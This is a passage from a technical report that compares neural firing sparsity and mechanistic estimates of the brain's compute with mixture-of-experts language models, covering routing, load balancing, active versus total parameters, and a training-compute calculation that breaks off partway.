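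Firing rates also vary by cortical layer. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed recordings from primary sensory areas and found the most firing in the middle and deep layers. Neurons nearer the surface spiked much less often, and some were silent. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* collects recordings from mouse motor cortex that show a similar pattern. They include a median of 0.3 spikes per second in layers 2 and 3, and 4.6 among the cells in the lower part of layer 5 that send signals out of the cortex. *Layer-Specific Physiological Features and Interlaminar Interactions in the Primary Visual Cortex* also reports that pyramidal cells in mouse visual cortex fire slowest in layers 2 and 3 and fastest in layer 5. An electrode's depth can therefore change the average rate considerably. The pattern isn't universal,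 though, since the deep layers were the quiet ones in the entorhinal results.

### Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness

Population sparseness describes how few neurons respond to one stimulus, while lifetime sparseness describes how few stimuli one neuron responds to. Suppose an experimenter records from 100 neurons while showing an animal 100 images, and each image activates five neurons. If the same five respond every time, activity is sparse across the population, but those five neurons are not selective at all. If different images activate different neurons, so that each neuron responds to five images, activity is sparse in both senses.

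The Treves–Rolls measure is a standard way to put a number on either kind. For n firing rates r₁ to rₙ, it is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates:

a = (Σ rᵢ ÷ n)² ÷ (Σ rᵢ² ÷ n)

Population sparseness uses the rates of n neurons during one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness uses one neuron's rates across n stimuli. If all the rates are equal, a is 1. If a fraction f of them are equal and the rest are zero, a is f, so a lower value means sparser activity. In the example, the population value is 0.05 for every image. Each neuron's lifetime value is also 0.05 if the neurons take turns responding, but if the same five always respond, the lifetime value for those five is 1.

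For rates that follow a lognormal distribution exactly, a equals (median ÷ mean)². The rat auditory data then give (2.8 ÷ 4.9)², or about 0.33. The gamma curve for mouse barrel cortex gives 0.23 once the silent neurons are included. These values measure how unequal the neurons' average rates are, not the fraction of neurons active at once.

Hromádka and colleagues measured activity more directly while playing tones, sweeps, noise and natural sounds. They counted a neuron as strongly driven if its rate rose by more than 20 spikes per second, which is one extra spike in 50 milliseconds. Fewer than 5% of neurons passed this threshold at any instant. About 10% showed any reliable increase during a given 50-millisecond period, and half of the neurons tested showed no change in rate for any stimulus. The mean rate rose from 4.9 to 7.0 spikes per second during the first part of a tone, so a small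 group of neurons supplied most of the extra spikes.

Real neurons fall between the two extremes in the example. Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that the same minority of neurons tends to fire fast during sleep, exploration and visits to unfamiliar mazes. In the hippocampus, many neurons fire only when an animal is in a particular place. About 20% of these place cells kept their preferred location over weeks to months, while the rest could lose theirs.

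### How the time window changes the answer

If a neuron fires at random at an average rate r, the chance that it stays silent throughout a window of length w is e^(−r × w). The expected fraction of neurons that fire at least once is therefore

fraction active = 1 − e^(−r × w)

For very short windows, the fraction is close to r × w, so doubling the window nearly doubles it. In longer windows, the fraction rises more slowly because more of the spikes come from neurons that have already fired.

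The formula assumes that every neuron fires at the same rate. If rates are unequal, fewer neurons are active in a window for the same average rate, because the busiest ones fire repeatedly. The lower half of the table shows this effect, using the shape of the gamma curve that Levenstein and Okun fitted to mouse barrel cortex and changing only the average.

| Average spikes per second | 10 ms | 100 ms | 1 s |
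|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16, equal rates | 0.16% | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| 1, equal rates | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.16, unequal rates | 0.16% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 1, unequal rates | 1.0% | 8.5% | 38.7% |

The same brain could have 1% or 39% of its neurons active, depending on the length of the time window in which activity is counted. It could therefore look sparser or denser than an AI model that uses a few per cent of its parameters for each token.

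Neurons also don't fire independently, so the fraction that is active changes from moment to moment. Buzsáki and Mizuseki show two brief bursts of coordinated activity in the hippocampus. Of 75 recorded cells, 7 fired in one burst and 12 in the other. Across many such bursts, the fraction of cells that fired followed a lognormal distribution, with many small bursts and a few large ones.

Some neurons don't fire even over a long period. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)* describes 50-second simulations in which between 6.6% and 42.5% of the neurons in each group fired at least once. If every neuron had fired at random at the same average rate of only 0.16 spikes per second, more than 99.9% would have fired at least once.

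### Sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding theory offers a reason for selective firing that doesn't start from the price of a spike. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately while keeping as few of them active as possible. Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned this idea into a model, which Rentzeperis and colleagues set out in full. The model rebuilds a small patch of an image by adding up patterns, each multiplied by the activity of one unit:

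image = Σ (activityᵢ × patternᵢ) + noise

It has more patterns than the patch has pixels, so many combinations would work. The model chooses among them by minimising

½ × (squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (penalty for activity)

A larger λ gives sparser activity and a less accurate image. The computer repeatedly finds the best activities for a patch while holding the patterns fixed, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

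After training on natural images, the patterns become small bars and edges, each with a particular position, orientation and scale. They closely resemble the features that neurons called simple cells respond to in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Nobody programmed the model to find edges, so the resemblance is good evidence that the visual cortex does something similar. The theory predicts that an image will strongly activate only a few, highly selective neurons, and that the cortex will have many more neurons than inputs. V1 fits the second prediction, since about 30 incoming neurons supply a patch of roughly 4,000 V1 neurons.

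The theory doesn't predict what percentage of neurons should be active, because the modeller chooses λ. Nor can we infer the percentage from the shape of the learned patterns. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared a penalty on total activity with one that approximates a count of the active units. At the same level of sparsity, both produced patterns like those in V1, but the second reconstructed images about five times as well, and the first needed ten times as many units to match it. A model can therefore reproduce the features that neurons respond to and still be wrong about how many neurons the brain needs.

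### Where activity is denser

Most of the evidence for sparse firing concerns pyramidal cells, which send excitatory signals. Inhibitory interneurons are fewer but usually fire faster. In *Cell-type-specific firing patterns in a V1 cortical column model*, a simulation adjusted to match recordings, pyramidal cells average about two spikes per second in layer 5 and about one or fewer in the other layers. The inhibitory cells fire faster than the pyramidal cells in every layer, except for one type in layer 4. Even a few interneurons can noticeably change the distribution of firing rates. Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that removing 7 probable interneurons from the 145 neurons in the rat auditory data made the distribution almost identical to that of excitatory neurons in human cortex.

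Neurons in some areas fire at high rates even without an obvious stimulus. AI Impacts cites recordings in which neurons in the temporal cortex of awake macaques averaged 18 spikes per second while the animals watched video and 14 while they looked at a blank screen. The experimenters used only cells that responded to images, so these averages overstate the rate for the whole area, but they show that activity in a selected group can be far from sparse. In the mouse data that Levenstein and Okun analysed, neurons in the sensory thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, fired faster than cortical neurons, and their spikes were spread more evenly across cells.

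The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, so it could change the overall average more than any of these areas. Energy limits its granule cells less than it limits cortical neurons, so we can't safely assume that they fire at the cortical rate.

Neurons that do not spike can still be active. Barth and Poulet describe voltage changes below the spiking threshold as "decidedly non-sparse" in the upper layers of the cortex, even though spikes there are rare. This follows from the number of connections. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, whose input neurons average 0.2 spikes per second, receives about 2,000 spikes per second even if it never fires.

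## From firing rates to an estimate of the brain's compute

A forecaster can turn a firing rate into an estimate of compute by multiplying it by the number of synapses and by the number of operations each arriving spike requires. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. He gives it the most weight of the four methods he considers.

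### Carlsmith's calculation

The human brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. For the average firing rate, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He relies mostly on the brain's energy budget, so his range is close to the one that the evidence on human cortex supports. The number of spikes that arrive at synapses is then

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

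Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. One FLOP is enough to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The sum doesn't need much precision, since most of the studies he cites suggest that a synapse's strength holds only a few bits. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would do, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

The upper figure allows for more realistic synapses. A spike's effect on the receiving cell builds up and fades instead of arriving all at once, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP to calculate this response over 20 milliseconds. The other 60 are a cushion for whatever else the simple model leaves out. Multiplying again gives

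10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also estimates the compute needed for learning and for determining whether each neuron fires. Both estimates fall in about the same range, so he leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He admits that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

The firing rate in this calculation should be an average across synapses, which may differ from the average across neurons. The cerebellum's granule cells, for example, have comparatively few synapses each, so their firing rate matters less than their large number suggests. If neurons that fire more also tend to have more synapses, averaging across neurons undercounts the spikes that reach synapses. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 spikes per second, which would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸, is possible but unlikely.

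### What the estimate means

Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures are for running a finished system, and they assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth. Training the system takes far more computation.

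The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much compute would be enough to do what the brain does, not the minimum needed or the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge were made of steel, no particular number of bricks would be equivalent to it, but a builder could still work out how many would do the same job.

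A mechanistic estimate can also be much too high because it models the wrong parts. Carlsmith applies the method to a V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. Individual neurons may be similarly poor units for counting the brain's computation. In one study he cites, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

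Carlsmith finds the arguments for budgets below his range more convincing than those for budgets above it. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than to show that a task requires it.

### Counting every synapse at every millisecond

The whole estimate depends on the sparse-FLOPs assumption, which allows no operations for a synapse when no spike arrives. The alternative is to divide time into short steps and update every synapse at each one. With steps of one millisecond, the count is

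10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

At one FLOP per update, this already equals or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. The number of synapses is the same in both counts, so it cancels when we compare them:

1,000 steps per second ÷ 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1,000 to 10,000

This ratio measures how much the sparsity of the brain's spikes reduces the compute estimate. At these firing rates, only 0.01% to 0.1% of synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond, and the event-based count includes only those.

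The factor depends on the simulator's time step as well as on how sparsely the brain fires. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that simulations of this kind typically update all neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds. With that time step, the factor becomes 10,000 to 100,000.

Time steps are a natural choice for brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics as well as its behaviour. The best-known estimates come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels of detail that workshop participants thought most plausible: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical behaviour inside neurons, and 10²⁵ for a model that also tracks the cells' chemistry. Their full range runs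 from 10¹⁵ for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

The figure of 10¹⁸ is close to the time-step count above. Carlsmith notes that it may be too low by Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, since 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second would need 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Both figures are compatible with his 10¹⁵ because they are for an emulation, which has to copy how a particular brain works, while his is only for matching the brain's performance.

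### The cost of deciding whether to fire

A simulator that skips silent synapses still has to simulate the neurons. Between spikes, a neuron's voltage keeps changing as inputs arrive and charge leaks away, so the simulator may have to check at every time step whether the neuron should fire. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation has thousands of times more time steps than each neuron has spikes, so checking every neuron at every step would take roughly as many updates as processing every spike at every synapse it reaches.

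Carlsmith takes the FLOP counts for several neuron models from a 2004 paper by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. The simplest, integrate-and-fire models, add up inputs until the voltage reaches a threshold. They and some slightly richer models need 5 to 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about as much as Carlsmith's best guess for the entire brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the ion currents behind a spike, needs 120 FLOP per neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

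This overhead greatly reduces how much compute sparse firing can save. The table compares a simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond with one that updates each synapse only when a spike reaches it. Both use one FLOP per synapse update and the same amount of compute for the neurons.

| Neuron model | Cost for 10¹¹ neurons (FLOP/s) | Saving with 10¹⁴ synapses at 0.1 spikes per second | Saving with 10¹⁵ synapses at 1 spike per second |
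|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses only, no neuron cost | 0 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| ReLU every 10 ms | 10¹³ | 5,000 times | 990 times |
| Izhikevich's model every 1 ms | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 77 times | 435 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley every 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 times | 9 times |

The case with the fewest spikes has the largest saving in the first row but the smallest in the last, because once spikes arriving at synapses account for only a small part of the computation, making them rarer hardly changes the total.

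Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that event-based synapses would cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even if fairly detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still updated at every step. The estimates differ partly because their simulations update synapses every 0.1 milliseconds. Using that time step raises the savings in the last row to about 9 and 84 times. Their detailed synapses also change strength from one spike to the next, which probably takes more than one FLOP per update, so an event-based method saves more. They warn that the saving can shrink in large, densely connected networks with high spike rates, because tracking so many events also takes computation.

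A simulator might also avoid checking neurons at every step. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then work out when it would have fired. Sarpeshkar appears to go further and counts 1,200 FLOP, the amount needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, only when a neuron spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the whole brain would require between 1.2 × 10¹³ and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Skipping a neuron that doesn't fire is harder to justify than skipping a silent synapse, since the neuron has still combined thousands of inputs.

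The saving also depends on how detailed the neuron model must be. Izhikevich argues that basic integrate-and-fire models can't reproduce common behaviour, such as a neuron gradually slowing its firing during steady input, but that his own model can, using 13 FLOP per millisecond. In another study that Carlsmith cites, a simple model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds, though nobody knows whether the detailed model captures everything that matters in a living neuron. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley models are probably more detailed than the task requires, and uses the compute they need as his upper estimate for firing decisions.

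Some researchers want estimates to use more detailed models of neurons. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) first estimates the compute of a fruit fly's brain at 10⁹ FLOP/s, assuming each neuron has 1,000 synapses and spikes 10 times per second. It then rejects the simple neuron model behind this figure as almost certainly too unrealistic. The estimate works out to 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 120 times as much.

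### Processes that continue between spikes

A synapse can change while no spikes are arriving, but a program doesn't necessarily have to follow the change step by step. Suppose that a spike raises some quantity at a synapse, which then decays at a steady proportional rate. After time t, its value is

value = starting value × e^(−t ÷ τ)

where τ is a constant that sets the speed of the decay. A program can store the time of the last spike and apply this formula once, when the next spike arrives. The sparse-FLOPs assumption is therefore compatible with some continuous processes. It fails when the quantity interacts with others in ways that no such shortcut can capture. Zanichelli and colleagues give Hodgkin-Huxley neurons as an example of a model whose continuous dynamics make it hard to convert to event-based form.

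If there is no shortcut, the compute needed per spike depends on how long the spike's effects last. A synapse that needs one FLOP per millisecond for 100 milliseconds after each spike uses 100 FLOP per spike, Carlsmith's upper figure. At one spike per second, it needs updates a tenth of the time, so counting events lowers the estimate by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. If the effects always last until the next spike, counting events does not lower the estimate.

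A synapse might also need far more than 100 FLOP per spike. Suppose each synapse needs 1,000 FLOP per second, or one per millisecond. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, each synapse would use 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, which is 10 to 100 times Carlsmith's upper figure. An estimate this high could therefore be right even if synapses do nothing between spikes, provided that each spike sets off enough computation.

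Learning is the most plausible source of such extra work. The brain stores much of what it learns by changing the strength of synapses, a process called synaptic plasticity. In a Hebbian rule, the classic model, the change depends on the activity of the cells on both sides of the synapse, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. If updates happen only when spikes arrive, they require between 3 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Also updating after the receiving neuron's own spikes would roughly double this. If every synapse needs an update each millisecond, the requirement rises to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

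Learning may require fast computation even though many of the physical changes involved are slow. Over two weeks, adult mice gained and lost only 3–5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. But a synapse might process information quickly to determine a change that it makes slowly, and some forms of plasticity depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. An event-based program could handle these by recording spike times, but more elaborate models give each synapse several variables that influence one another over different periods. Carlsmith estimates, very tentatively, that one such model needs 2 to 30 times as many FLOP as a model with a single number per synapse. His best guess is that 100 FLOP per spike covers learning, though he regards this as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

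Some cells also send graded signals, which vary continuously instead of arriving as spikes. The retina's light-sensitive cells release transmitter this way. Each eye has only about 100 million of them, so updating their output every millisecond would add little to the total. In some other neurons, the voltage before a spike affects how much transmitter the spike releases. A program could calculate that effect when the spike occurs.

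Gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between neurons, are harder to dismiss. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a modeller can treat one as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, a single gap junction needs as much compute as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second, or 10,000 that each receive one spike every ten seconds. Even if one connection in 1,000 were a gap junction, they could double the compute needed for signalling between cells. Carlsmith doubts that they add much, but mainly because neuroscientists treat them as relatively unimportant.

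### Computation inside dendrites

The simplest neuron models add up all the inputs in one place, but *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that the branches of a real dendrite act as partly independent units and produce their own electrical spikes. Some of these spikes stay within a branch, and others last 50 to 100 milliseconds. In human cortex, a single branch can compute "exclusive or", which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. An artificial network normally needs an extra layer to do that.

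The brain's activity remains sparse even when dendritic spikes are counted. In recordings that Carlsmith cites, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. A branch that spikes ten times per second is still silent in about 99% of one-millisecond windows. Simulating dendrites takes a lot of compute only if the simulator has to constantly check whether each branch should spike.

Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time, suggested a reason to expect that computation in dendrites adds only modestly to the total. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input passes through only one branch on its way to the cell body. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one function that takes 10 FLOP uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each combine 100 inputs and apply their own function first, the total rises to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs,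 the total would be about 11 times the original.

This argument assumes that the model uses one FLOP for every input at every step. If it uses one only when a spike arrives, dendrites can take far more compute than the inputs do. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each firing once per second, receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. Checking 100 branches in the same millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, takes 1,000 FLOP.

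The highest estimate based on dendrites comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. The output was hard to predict because of NMDA receptors, which open only if transmitter binds to them while the local voltage is already high. When they removed those receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

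Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run the seven-layer network. The first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications per millisecond, and the remaining six take 3.4 million. With additions included, the total is nearly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

That total is a dense count, which includes multiplications by zero. If the network's inputs are 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike, and each synapse receives one spike per second, 99.9% of the inputs are zero. Skipping them would remove almost all of the 5.7 million multiplications in the first layer but none of the 3.4 million in the later layers, so the estimate for the brain would fall only to about 7 × 10²⁰.

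The more important doubt is whether a neuron's computation requires such a large network. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller one could probably do the same job, and theirs had to predict the exact voltage as well as the spikes. A system can also be hard to predict without doing anything useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. He treats the Beniaguev study as a sign of possible hidden complexity and considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions take. Hu and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how finely a model should divide a dendrite.

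### Estimates from artificial networks and supercomputers

Another way to estimate the brain's compute is to find an artificial system that performs the same task as one part of the brain and scale up the compute it uses. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling up by the brain's size, energy use or number of cells and synapses gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

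These calculations don't use the sparse-FLOPs assumption, because they start from the operations an artificial system performs, including any multiplications by zero. It is hard to test the assumption with them, though, because Moravec left out much of what the retina does, and Carlsmith suspects that the newer networks use many more FLOP than the task requires.

AI Impacts estimates the brain's compute from how much communication happens within it. It estimates that the brain passes between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals along its connections each second, and that supercomputers perform roughly 500 FLOP for every signal they pass along a connection in a standard test. If the same ratio held for the brain, its compute would be between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This method still counts spikes, but it allows 500 FLOP for each one, five times Carlsmith's upper figure. AI Impacts has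 not investigated whether the ratio for supercomputers applies to brains.

### Older and newer estimates

Many older estimates used Carlsmith's method but assumed higher firing rates. His survey includes figures from Ralph Merkle (1989), Nick Bostrom (1998), Ray Kurzweil (1999) and Max Tegmark (2017). The last column of the table shows these figures recalculated at one spike per second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals or calculations per synapse per second | Total per second | Total at one per second |
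|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

The totals don't all use the same unit (Bostrom, for example, counts five bits for each signal), but using the same firing rate for all of them reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from 250 to 25. The three older estimates predate Lennie's 2003 energy calculation and come from a time when most recordings were made with electrodes that were more likely to detect busy neurons. This bias may explain their high rates.

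Newer work hasn't settled on one figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, as a convenient unit of comparison, not as the amount of computing that would reproduce a mind.

Two papers from 2025 differ much more. *More than MACs* assumes an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time a neuron fires, or roughly one per synapse, but it uses a neuron's maximum firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, instead of an average. Its estimate is 1,200 to 2,500 times as high, almost entirely because of the higher firing rate.

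## Mixture-of-experts models: how they work and how much training compute they save

The designers of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model choose how much of it is inactive, whereas researchers have to infer a brain's inactivity from recordings and energy use. Anyone who knows an MoE model's parameter counts can therefore work out how many operations it skips for each token. It is harder to determine how much training compute this saves, because an MoE model usually learns more from the same text than a dense model the size of its active parameters, but less than one the size of its total parameters. Researchers therefore measure the saving with a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss.

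### One token through an MoE layer

A token enters the layer as a vector x, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. For each expert, the router holds a list of learned weights of the same length. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and a simple function turns the result into a positive score sᵢ for expert i. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

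y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. A common choice for gᵢ is the expert's score divided by the total score of the chosen experts, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose four experts have scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer runs only the first and third experts. It divides each of their scores by the sum of the two, 1.15, which gives their outputs weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Many models add a shared expert that runs for every token. The next MoE layer has its own router and experts, so it makes a new selection for the token.

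The router learns through the weights gᵢ. If a larger contribution from the third expert would have lowered the loss, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that the router gets no signal to learn from if k is 1 and the weights must add up to 1, because the single weight is then 1 whatever the score.

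Despite the name "expert", researchers have not clearly observed experts specialising in particular subjects, even in leading models, according to Li and colleagues.

Routing takes little computation compared with running the experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a test model built by the Chinese company Ant Group. The model's token vectors have 2,048 numbers, and an MoE layer has 384 experts plus a shared one. The router therefore has 384 × 2,048, or about 0.8 million, weights, while the 13 experts that run for each token have about 31 million in total.

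### Load balancing

Without a constraint, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so its output becomes more useful and its scores rise further. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient, so it doesn't improve. In the worst case, the router sends every token to the same k experts, and the model becomes a small dense network that still takes up the memory of a large one.

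Imbalance also wastes time because developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and each step lasts until the busiest chip finishes. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can process and drop the rest, which then pass through the layer without going through that expert.

The older remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty added to the training loss that grows as the experts' shares of tokens become more unequal. It works but also pushes the router away from the choices that would predict the text best. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, mainly uses a different method, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The layer adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts but ignores the bias when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the program adjusts the biases according to how many tokens each expert received.

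In the example above, suppose the third expert is overloaded and has a bias of −0.30. Its score for selection falls from 0.55 to 0.25, below the second expert's 0.30, so the layer runs the first and second experts instead. Their weights, still calculated from the original scores, are 0.67 and 0.33. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps separate biases for text and images, because an expert's total load could be balanced even if it received nearly all the images and hardly any text.

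Developers still combine several balancing methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding a slight balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. It also describes replacing the learned router in the first few layers with a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's identity. Early layers seem especially hard to balance. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) links the problem to Muon, a training algorithm also used for DeepSeek-V4. Tian and colleagues found that using ordinary dense layers at the start of the network reduces imbalance and has little effect on efficiency.

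Balance affects the model's quality as well as its speed. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, poor balance raised the loss and shifted the best design towards fewer, larger experts.

### From Shazeer's layer to trillion-parameter models

Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparsely gated MoE layer for language models in 2017. GShard (2021) made it practical to spread a very large MoE model over many chips. The Switch Transformer (2022) used only one expert per token, which simplified the design and reduced traffic between chips. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), the builders of these early models scaled them up by rule of thumb, with strong results but no careful scaling laws. Later designers split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token. DeepSeekMoE (2024) combined these small experts with shared ones, and DeepSeek's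 current models still use that layout.

### Total and active parameters of current models

The largest models whose parameters anyone can download are now mostly MoEs. DeepSeek's own reports cover its V4 and V4.1 models. Its release list shows V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026 and updated in October, as its latest. The other developers' reports in the table are *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a South Korean model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives those for its Kimi K3. The table includes the older DeepSeek-V3 for comparison, with figures from Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), a Chinese news report on the return of very large models.

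| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Huxiu |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
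| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | *Trained Agentic Context Management* |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% | *K2-Horizon* |

The shares are of parameters. Counted by experts, Kimi K2's share would be 2.1%, since it chooses 8 of 384.

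DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for most tokens it reads, because those tokens skip much of the second half of the network. It also has 196 billion parameters in a separate memory called Engram and looks up a few entries there at a time. Including that memory in the total would lower the active share to 2.1%.

Developers expect total parameter counts to keep growing. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans a model with 8 trillion parameters and that Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion. However, the share of parameters that are active has not fallen steadily. For example, Kimi K3 uses a slightly larger share than Kimi K2 did.

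### Training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With total parameters, it gives

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

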